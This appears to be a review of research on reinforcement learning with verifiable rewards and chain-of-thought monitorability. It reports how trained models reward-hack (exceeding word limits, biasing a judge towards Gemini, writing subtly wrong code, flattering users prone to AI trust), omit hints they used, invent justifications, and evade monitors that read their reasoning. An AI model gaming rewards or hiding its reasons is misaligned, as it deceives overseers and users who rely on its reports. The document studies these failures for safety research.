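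SR and CIR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17). Most tasks ended with low scores on both measures in the smallest model, whereas SR generally rose in the largest.

This is probably because the models didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues repeated the training but instructed the models to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This repeats the result of the loan experiment on a larger scale, except that here the trace often shrank instead of giving other reasons.

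The paper reports that a little fine-tuning on good traces, or an extra reward for CIR or SR, raises both scores, so the low scores are not a fixed limit of these models.

In another run, on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the same training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. The 45-point accuracy gain falls short of the 50-point rule, so whether a task calls for intermediate steps may matter more than the exact size of the gain.

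The paper presents a trace from the end of this run as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). This is the wrong region, but its area is also 4.5, so the answer receives full reward. A trace like this could score well on CIR and SR, since the model may well have used it and a reader can follow it to 4.5.

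### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, set out to detect this kind of success. They began with a dispute over Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Earlier studies had found that a base model (the model before RLVR) catches up with its trained version once $K$ is large enough. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

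Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were lucky guesses. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the reasoning is correct too. If $C$ of $G$ attempts have the right answer and $D$ of those also have correct reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

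Each fraction is the chance that $K$ attempts drawn from the $G$ attempts contain no success. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer and 1 has a sound solution, Pass@2 is 0.67 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.20.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each reasoning trace three times. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American maths competition, the base model caught up under Pass@K, which requires only one correct final answer in K attempts. It stayed clearly behind up to 1,024 attempts under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct.

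The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike the training data. A maths model trained on another model's traces before RLVR also showed no distinct gap, perhaps because it had already learned most of what it could have learned from the reward.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training to see when the improvement begins. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose within the first 20 steps of 16 gradient updates each. They also fine-tuned the base model on traces from different stages of the run. Training on later traces worked better, and training on the finished model's traces reproduced nearly all of its accuracy. This held even for traces in which the judge had found errors, so the result doesn't depend on the judge being right every time.

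### Why correct reasoning could spread without a reward of its own

The theory behind these results needs only the advantage. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, so the average advantages are

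$$\underbrace{\alpha - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}_{\text{correct reasoning}}, \qquad \underbrace{\beta - \mu = -p\,(\alpha-\beta)}_{\text{incorrect reasoning}}$$

Wen and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't affect the signs. If a quarter of the rollouts reason correctly, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, then before this division correct reasoning gets +0.45 on average and incorrect reasoning gets −0.15. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training favours correct reasoning even though the grader never reads it. Wen and colleagues call this condition the Logic Prior and expect pre-training to supply it.

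The condition can fail when a base model holds a false belief that happens to produce right answers, because training will then reinforce that belief. Wen and colleagues suspect that something like this caused the poor readability and mixed languages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RLVR directly from its base model.

Even when the condition holds, it holds only on average. The triangle trace, for example, gets the same advantage as a correct solution to the same problem. In the repeated training run, the model learned to answer most of the fully learned problems correctly almost every time. Yet after 400 steps, the median share of those right answers that had correct reasoning was only about 0.7. Once every rollout passes, the reward can't reduce the remaining incorrect reasoning.

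### Task, model or metric?

The formula may also explain why Yu and colleagues found so little improvement on many puzzles. A model that can answer without reasoning will be right about as often whatever reasoning it writes, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal and both advantages are close to zero. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be wide on AIME problems. This is an inference, because neither group measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the puzzles, but the MATH run supports it. In that run, the same training method improved reasoning by Yu and colleagues' own measures, on far smaller models than Wen and colleagues used.

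Model size and starting point probably matter too, given the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen models, but the task seems to matter more.

CoT-Pass@K rises with accuracy unless the reasoning gets worse, so it can rise even when correct answers are no more likely to have correct reasoning. For example, if accuracy goes from 20% to 60%, and 70% of correct answers have correct reasoning both before and after, CoT-Pass@1 triples from 0.14 to 0.42.

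Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *FAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of maths problems and used a larger model to check right answers for flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Wen and colleagues' run ended near the same level, but its share of correct reasoning rose during training. The different base models and judges may explain why only their run showed an improvement.

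Ding and colleagues also found that flawed solutions can be useful early in training. When they treated correct answers reached through flawed reasoning as failures, the model learned more slowly at first but did better later.

A more serious doubt is whether the judges can detect flawed reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) repeated the original procedure on solutions with errors planted in either the reasoning or the final answer. The judges mostly responded to whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. They did not reliably detect the planted reasoning errors, and they passed most of the wrong answers. The average difference between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K also shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 over two generations of models, so CoT-Pass@K adds little for newer models.

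This weakens the AIME result but doesn't overturn it. Wen and colleagues hand-checked cases in which the judge had rejected the reasoning behind a correct answer, and they agreed with the rejections. In one, the base model had assumed that a rhombus must be a square. The audit casts doubt mainly on the traces that judges accept. If RLVR makes traces more internally consistent, judges will accept more of them whether or not they are valid.

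*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found such an effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training made neighbouring steps more consistent with each other, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve, but it did not guarantee a valid solution. Some of the gap on AIME could therefore be a gap in consistency. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the traces really improved.

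*Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that better task performance did not reliably go with better monitorability. It tracked two small models that could already reason. Maths training raised their monitorability score, measured as g-mean squared, by 0.11 on average in the first 300 steps, but the score fell by 0.04 from that peak over the next 500.

Harder tasks don't always seem to produce better reasoning. In one experiment, the smaller model reached an average score of 0.39 after training on easy problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones. It seldom solved the hard problems, so it had few successes to learn from. A task probably has to be hard enough to need reasoning but easy enough for the model to solve fairly often.

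### Right answers by illegitimate shortcuts

The experiments so far used small or medium-sized models. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for unsound solutions from leading commercial and open models on science benchmarks. They define solution hacking as reaching the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. The answer key is correct, but it is a misspecified reward if the intended task is to derive the answer.

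In one example, a model has to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalls thallium sulphate, confirms that the figure fits, and stops. It never computes the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hasn't ruled them out.

Three models voted on whether each solution was a hack, and none of them judged its own work. The flagged share rose steeply with difficulty:

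| Problems | Solutions flagged as hacks |
|---|---|
| Textbook and other easy problems | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 37.4% |

On the two harder sets, the share of credited answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models.

Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds. Subject experts with PhDs labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel missed 39% of the hacks the experts confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. But at those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than about 30% of solutions are hacks, so the lower-bound claim is safer for weak models on hard problems than for the 8.2% rate.

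The definition is also debatable in borderline cases. In one of the paper's main examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested odd numbers near it and found the primes. The paper counts this as a hack because it skips the intended number theory, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking their product is enough to prove the answer correct.

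An experiment with prompts gives a better estimate of how much the shortcuts raised accuracy. The strictest prompt banned them, required the model to plan first, and let it report that it couldn't solve the problem. Flagged hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy, 4.8 had come from hacked answers and 3.4 from honest solutions that the models no longer produced.

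Ren and colleagues suggest that RLVR may encourage models to guess and check, since a reward for the final answer makes guessing better than giving up and doesn't distinguish a derived answer from a guessed one. They offer this as a conjecture "without claiming causality" and leave a controlled training experiment to later work.

Their own data give it mixed support. Hack rates fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. Successive versions differ in too many ways to show what reinforcement learning contributed.

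Models can also reach right answers through unsound reasoning when they are trained without outcome rewards. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models trained on clean worked solutions to synthetic school maths problems. As the problems grew from 15 operations to 23, beyond the length seen in training, the share of right answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6%. Half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of form and arithmetic. Difficulty alone may therefore explain part of what Ren and colleagues saw.

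### Reasoning that leaks into the response

Even when rewarding correct answers produces more and better reasoning, the model may not have learned anything new. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3, a family of hybrid models that can either think before answering or answer directly. In direct mode, the prompt already contains an empty thinking block, and the model continues from there.

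Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 in the direct mode, rewarding only correct answers to maths problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. The model also began to reason in the part of the text meant only for the answer. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 per response to 13.

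To find out whether this caused the gain, they identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that separate its two modes. While the trained model wrote its responses, they reset its activations along those directions to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain, while resetting the same number of control directions removed 22%. Setting the original model's activations along the identified directions to the trained model's values gave it half of the gain without any training.

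Amplifying the change that training had made to the weights raised accuracy to as much as 72%, still below the 74% that the original model reaches in its thinking mode. The amplified models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block without having opened one.

The reward has no term for thinking, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They sampled 20 responses from the original model to each of 256 training questions, divided them into groups of five, and gave each right answer a reward of +1 and each wrong answer −1. They then used the original model's probabilities to score how much each response resembled the thinking mode. In the table, a resemblance of 50% means that a response resembles thinking no more than a randomly chosen one does.

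| Right answers in the group of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each right answer | +1.79 | +1.10 | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.45 | −0.73 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| Resemblance to thinking, right answers | 57.8% | 54.3% | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| Resemblance to thinking, wrong answers | 51.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% | 38.0% |

Responses look more like thinking on hard questions, where few of the five responses are right. On these questions, a right answer also earns the largest advantage and a wrong one gets the smallest penalty. This comparison mixes different questions, but the same tendency appears among responses to the same question, where right answers resemble thinking more than wrong ones do by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

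The differences are small, but they still give the update a direction. A single training step with the real advantages moved the model's activations towards the thinking mode by 0.0075, on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the modes. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the advantages within each group, the step moved the activations 0.0022 the other way.

This is the mechanism Wen and colleagues describe, applied to thinking instead of correct reasoning, but it favours the view that RLVR mainly brings out abilities a model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic, where training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the model's internal representation of its reasoning errors. But Qwen3 had learned to think before these experiments began, so they can't show how a model acquires that ability.

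The leak also means that a monitor should read the text outside the thinking block. The block is empty in these responses, so a monitor that reads only the block would miss all of the reasoning that training had brought back.

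## What happens to the reasoning when the reward differs from the intended task?

Most of the experiments described so far rewarded correct answers. When the reward favours something other than the intended task, training still changes the reasoning in whatever way raises the reward. The model can then keep writing about the aim stated in the prompt while its output serves the rewarded one.

### Unaligned gradients

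Let $r_t$ be the true reward, which scores an output as the intended task would, and $r_m$ the misspecified reward that developers actually train on. Their expected values are $J_t$ and $J_m$. Training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $J_m$, and the effect of that step on the true reward is approximately

$$\Delta J_t \approx \eta\, \nabla J_t \cdot \nabla J_m$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the model gets better at the intended task even though the reward is imperfect. If the product is negative, the gradient is unaligned, meaning that the step raises the reward while moving the model away from the intended task.

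An imperfect reward doesn't always produce an unaligned gradient. In the leap-year group, the first update makes the correct program and the two hacks more likely, and the failing program less likely. The gradient can become unaligned later if hacks pass the tests more reliably than honest attempts and begin to displace them.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two. The main direction of weight change also shifted more than in a clean run. In the clean run, the directions after 20 and 80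 steps had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in a few layers. This is a preliminary study of one small model.

Which errors in a reward do this kind of damage? Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for a simplified model with a single prompt. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the logit of an output $y$ (the score that determines its probability) changes at the rate

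$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A_m(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $A_m(y)$ is its advantage under the misspecified reward. A wrong reward for a very rare output hardly matters because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. A wrong reward that is still below average usually doesn't matter either, because the output loses probability anyway. An error can even help when mediocre outputs are much more common than the best ones, because giving the mediocre outputs too little reward can stop the model from settling on them.

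A hack is harmful when the model already produces it fairly often and it earns an above-average reward. A rare hack is harmless only for a while, because in Shang and colleagues' bound, the threshold for a negligible starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Under the policy gradient, a reasoning token's average credit is the change it makes to the chance of reward, which here is the misspecified reward. This holds whatever the reasoning says about the reward. Suppose the reward goes to long answers and the model writes "I must stay under 909 words". The sentence loses credit only while it makes the answer shorter. The model can avoid that loss by dropping the sentence or by keeping it but no longer acting on it, and both earn the same reward.

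Training would reinforce a sentence that states the rewarded aim, such as "the grader wants long answers", if that sentence made long answers more likely. But this can happen only if the model sometimes writes the sentence, and the model never sees the reward function, only the prompt, which states the intended task.

### A testbed with paired rewards

Yan and Hewitt built their experiments to isolate this effect. For each task they trained two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with the misspecified reward and one, the control, with the true reward. Many earlier studies induced hacking by putting a cue into the prompt, such as a note giving the answer, so a monitor could succeed just by detecting that the reasoning repeats the cue. A monitor can't do this when both models get identical prompts.

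| Task | Instruction in the prompt | True reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | 1 if the answer is within the limit, otherwise 0 | 1 if the answer is over the limit, otherwise 0 |
| Judge | Score two responses fairly, one from a Gemini model and one from a Claude model | Highest for an even split | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude |
| Coding | Write code that passes all the tests | 1 if the code passes all ten tests, otherwise 0 | 1 if it passes at least one test and fails at least one, otherwise 0 |

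On the length task, the two rewards add up to 1 for every properly formatted answer, so their gradients are exact opposites except for the effect of malformed or unfinished outputs, which get −1 from both. Yan and Hewitt set each model's word limit, between 909 and 1,472 words, so that about one in ten of its ordinary responses exceeded it. This made hacks rare at the start but common enough for training to reinforce them.

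The judge task uses pairs of responses that human voters had rated equally good. If $x$ is the score the model gives to Gemini, the rewards are

$$r_t = 1 - |x - 0.5|, \qquad r_m = 1 - |x - 0.9|$$

Moving $x$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the misspecified reward from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.6. A score counts as a hack if it is closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. The prompt labels each response with the family of the model that wrote it, so it contains the information needed for the hack. Yan and Hewitt chose Gemini as the favourite because none of the base models already favoured it when scoring pairs, so the bias had to come from training.

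The coding task uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. A program that fails every test earns nothing under either reward, so the model has to write code that is nearly right. The model can also write such code by accident, as the control model sometimes did.

The base models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters. Yan and Hewitt trained each model until its reward levelled off, which took 120 steps on the length task, 250 on the judge task and 800 on the coding task. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

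Two monitors, the stronger gpt-5.6-luna and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, received the prompt, the stated intent of the task and the chain of thought, but not the output. Each had to decide whether the model was pursuing the stated intent or a different one.

### Frequent hacks and few flags

The models trained on the misspecified reward hacked in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the controls. The stronger monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. The table gives the results at the end of training with that monitor:

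| Task and model | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Corrected score | Plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, gpt-oss-20b | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Length, gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Length, Nemotron | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Judge, gpt-oss-20b | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Judge, gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Judge, Nemotron | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
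| Coding, gpt-oss-20b | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Coding, gpt-oss-120b | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Coding, Nemotron | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Both scores are versions of g-mean squared. The corrected score measures how well the monitor can tell which rollouts are hacks. The plain score measures how well the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on, so every rollout from the first model counts as a positive, even if it isn't a hack.

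For gpt-oss-20b on the coding task, the correction $R$, which is the share of hacks attributable to the misspecified reward, is

$$R = \frac{0.67 - 0.15}{0.67} \approx 0.78$$

A monitor that flags 18% of the hacks therefore gets a corrected true positive rate of 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 0.23. On the length and judge tasks the controls never hacked, so $R$ is 1 and the correction changes nothing.

This calculation favors the monitor's score. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* explains that $R$, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction, is only a lower bound on the attributable share, because the misspecified reward may also have influenced some of the programs that would have failed a test anyway. The attributable share is between 78% and 100%, so the fair figure for this monitor is between 0.18 and 0.23. The comparison with the control also can't show which individual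 hacks the reward caused.

On the length task, some of the corrected scores are probably too harsh. Nemotron's corrected score is 0.08 and its plain score is 0.31, although the two should almost agree because nearly all its rollouts were hacks. The corrected score also depends on how often the monitor clears non-hacking rollouts, and Nemotron had almost none. If the monitor flagged a few of them, or if the calculation handles an empty group in a particular way, that could explain the whole gap. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses the same formula, sets the rate to 1 when there are no such rollouts. The plain score is the safer guide for this task, and it is still low.

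In the appendix's training curves, the hack rate rises in the models trained on the misspecified reward and stays flat in the controls, while monitorability scores remain low throughout for every model and task. The curves fit the description that hacks became common without ever becoming easy to detect from the reasoning better than they fit the word "degrades" in the paper's title, which suggests that monitorability fell from a higher level. Coding is a partial exception, because some of the coding models stopped writing most of their reasoning.

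### Reasoning about the stated task, and almost no reasoning

On the length task, the models wrote answers up to three times longer than the limit, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The reasoning looked like a sensible plan for following the instruction, so the monitor did not flag the rollouts.

The reasoning on the judge task rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. It often ended with the scores, so the monitor could see the strong preference for Gemini. But a single strong preference isn't suspicious, since an honest judge might think one response is much better. The bias would show up only across many rollouts, and the monitor read one at a time.

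On the coding task, scores varied widely between runs because the models wrote different amounts of reasoning. The corrected score for gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation just as large. In some runs the gpt-oss models kept drafting their solution in the reasoning, and the monitor could check the draft against the problem and find the bug. In others the reasoning shrank to a short phrase such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

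Both patterns make sense if the update doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the rewarded aim. The model can keep discussing the word limit after that discussion stops affecting the answer's length, and it can stop writing a draft if it earns the same reward without one. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls a hack explicit if the chain of thought states it and implicit if the chain of thought gives a plausible account without mentioning it. By these definitions, most of the hacks on the length task were implicit. A trace that consists of "Output code" fits neither definition because it contains no account.

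A better monitor helped only where the reasoning contained evidence to find. Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-5.6-luna roughly tripled the average corrected score, from 0.04 to 0.13, and the average plain score, from 0.05 to 0.17. The stronger monitor caught more of the length-task traces that listed too many topics to cover within the limit, and it was better at finding the bug in a draft on the coding task. On the judge task, it caught hardly any more hacks than the weaker monitor. A still stronger monitor might find more in the lists and drafts, but it couldn't find a bug in a trace that contains only the words "Output code", because the trace doesn't include the code.

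Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the trouble came from the open contradiction between prompt and reward. They repeated the length training without stating the word limit in the prompt, so that the model was no longer disobeying an instruction when it wrote a long answer. If contradiction were the cause, the scores should have recovered. On average they fell slightly, with the plain score going from 0.32 to 0.23, but the models differed:

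| Model | Plain score, limit stated | Plain score, limit removed | Words of reasoning, limit stated | Words of reasoning, limit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.14 | 120 | 250 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.51 | 160 | 236 |
| Nemotron | 0.31 | 0.05 | 152 | 107 |

The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b wrote the most and its score still fell by half. The difference came from gpt-oss-120b listing more of the topics it was going to cover, which let the monitor predict a long answer. The list didn't mention a reward for length, but it helped the monitor because an answer that covers more topics is usually longer.

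They could run this test only on the length task, because a request for code already implies that the code should work. Nemotron also learned the hack less fully without the stated limit, with a hack rate of 0.66, so its two scores come from somewhat different models.

### Giving the traces to an untrained model

If a monitor can't find the hack in the reasoning, the reasoning might contain no trace of it. Yan and Hewitt checked this by giving the reasoning from the hacking models to the original base models, which had never been trained on the misspecified reward, and letting them write the output. (They did this to compare ordinary traces with those from reward description training, their method for making models state what the reward favours.)

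On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit 85 to 93% of the time, though only about one in ten of their ordinary responses would have been that long. The reasoning must therefore have contained much of what caused the hack, probably in the lists of topics. The monitor usually detected no problem in the same text.

This resembles the loan experiment, in which the reasoning influenced the decision without stating the rule. It also fits the account of credit assignment above, as training reinforces longer lists of topics because they make long answers more likely.

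The untrained models also hacked often on the judge task, in 75 to 93% of cases, but this is less informative because they could copy the score at the end of the trace. On the coding task they hacked in only 26 to 36% of cases, about half the rate of the trained models. Many of the coding traces were too short to influence the untrained model, and with longer ones it sometimes restarted its own reasoning. Much of the coding hack therefore seems to happen after the reasoning ends, while the model writes the program.

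### Hacks that models learned but seldom mentioned

Anthropic had reported a similar gap a year and a half earlier in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025). It trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for choosing that answer. In one version the hint was a piece of the grader's code, and in another it was a line of data attached to the question.

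The model learned to use the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, its reasoning mentioned this hack less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. When asked what increases the risk of cancer, with a hint pointing to fish, the model argued at length that fish was correct and never mentioned the hint. In another trace, it worked towards the right answer and then switched to the hinted one without giving a reason.

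Even before this training, reasoning models often didn't mention hints they had used. Anthropic added hints to ordinary test questions and found that, among the answers that relied on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

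Anthropic also trained an earlier version of Claude with rewards for correct answers to difficult maths and coding problems. The rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. These rates are only roughly comparable with the figure of under 2%, which comes from different tests. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that a reward for solving hard problems encourages useful reasoning, while a reward for copying a hint gives the model no reason to mention the hint.

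*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides an independent check. Biddulph and Carroll mainly study a method that improves a model's instructions instead of its weights, but for comparison they also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on three tasks with misspecified rewards. They deliberately chose hacks that need no written reasoning.

In one task, the model links two words through a chain of common phrases and then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads the whole response, so a model that criticises its own work tends to lose reward. Models learned to hack the reward by leaving out the criticism. Those that did so more than 60% of the time stated the hack in their reasoning in about 1% of cases. In another task, models earned more reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user was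 the kind of person who trusts AI. In that task, the models with the highest hacking rates stated the strategy in about 45% of cases.

Both figures depend on how a judge reads ambiguous text. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5 as the judge and then rechecked a sample of traces with Claude Opus 5. The two judges disagreed on 38.5% of the traces from the task about delusional ideas, and Claude's labels would have raised the 45% to about 75%. Claude also found the hack stated more often in the word-chain traces. Human annotators also found some traces hard to judge. A typical difficult trace contained a remark that the user trusted AI, followed by agreement with the user, but no stated link between the two. Such cases may explain part of the disagreement between studies about how often models "admit" a hack.

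Their third task used the same kinds of hints as Anthropic's experiment, and here the models disclosed more. The untrained Qwen model already tended to mention hints whether or not it used them, which probably explains part of the contrast with Claude.

### When a hack needs written reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR replied to Anthropic's findings. It pointed out that Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down, and that a trace that omits such a simple step may still reveal a more complicated plan.

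To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps of arithmetic to decode. It attached them to hard maths questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Among 21,272 rollouts where the model had to reason to use the clue, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

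A detector that saw the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, flagged 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue. It also cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. The product of these rates is about 0.96, compared with Yan and Hewitt's average of 0.17. The detector flagged about 99% of cases even when the clue was simple enough to use without reasoning, so the difficulty of the clue can't explain the whole difference.

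The questions probably explain much of the rest. A correct answer to a very hard maths problem normally comes with a derivation, so an answer without one stands out even if the model never mentions a clue. A long answer or a strong preference for one response doesn't stand out like this. METR's models also hadn't been trained to use the clues. An unusual prompt made them do so, and METR acknowledged that the prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

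According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, a model may need to reason to solve a task without needing to reason about the factor a monitor is looking for. In one experiment, models diagnosed patients from symptoms and laboratory results. Among the correct diagnoses they could not have reached without reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the models almost never acknowledged this influence in their reasoning. The paper predicts that monitoring will become reliable only when the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to that factor.

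METR's harder clues probably meet that condition, since the model has to work through them before it can use them. Yan and Hewitt's coding hack doesn't, because mishandling one edge case in an otherwise correct program takes almost no reasoning, even when solving the LeetCode problem itself takes a good deal.

### Limits of the testbed

The rewards in Yan and Hewitt's experiments are nearly the opposite of what the prompts ask for. Ordinary misspecified rewards are usually closer to the intended task. Weak unit tests, for example, accept correct programs along with some wrong ones, while the coding reward in these experiments gives correct programs no credit. Inverting the reward is a sensible experimental choice because it makes hacks easy to label and ensures that almost every model learns them, but it leaves honest success unrewarded. In real training, hacks and honest solutions would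 compete, and the reasoning behind each could develop differently. The test without a stated word limit removes the contradiction in the prompt, but its reward still favours only long answers.

The training was also small in scale. Yan and Hewitt used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter, and their longest run was 800 steps. Training all the weights for many thousands of steps on many kinds of task could change a model's reasoning much more, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Anthropic found the same failure to mention the hacks in a commercial model's reasoning, which suggests that the basic problem isn't confined to adapters on open models, though the hacks it tested were just as simple.

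Some hacks would be easier to catch in practice than the results suggest, because the monitor's view is restricted. Counting the words in the output would catch every hack on the length task, and comparing scores across many pairs would reveal the preference for Gemini. The coding hack is harder to catch because a developer whose tests are wrong may have no other way to recognise the bug. The scores measure how much the reasoning reveals by itself, which matters most for hacks that no one knows how to find in the output.

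All three of Yan and Hewitt's hacks can also succeed with little or no planning. Biddulph and Carroll give the same caveat about their own tasks and note that monitors often do well on complex exploits in coding environments. A model that has to search a large codebase for a way to tamper with its grader may have to write down much of that search. Simple hacks still matter because flattery, padding and overconfidence also need no plan and are often hard to recognise from the answer alone.

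## What does penalising detected reward hacks do to behaviour and reasoning?

GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of its group, so penalising a detected hack also changes the advantages of the other rollouts, including any hack the detector missed.

### One caught hack and one missed hack

Take the leap-year group again, and suppose the detector looks for hard-coded answers. It catches the lookup list but misses the program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, which looks like an honest attempt. The table shows the advantage of each rollout under four policies:

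| Rollout | No action | Penalty of 1 on the caught hack | Caught hack screened out | Grader repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule (honest pass) | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.75 |
| Condition the wrong way round (honest failure) | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| Lookup list (caught hack) | +0.25 | −0.50 | no update | −0.25 |
| Divisible by 4 (missed hack) | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −0.25 |

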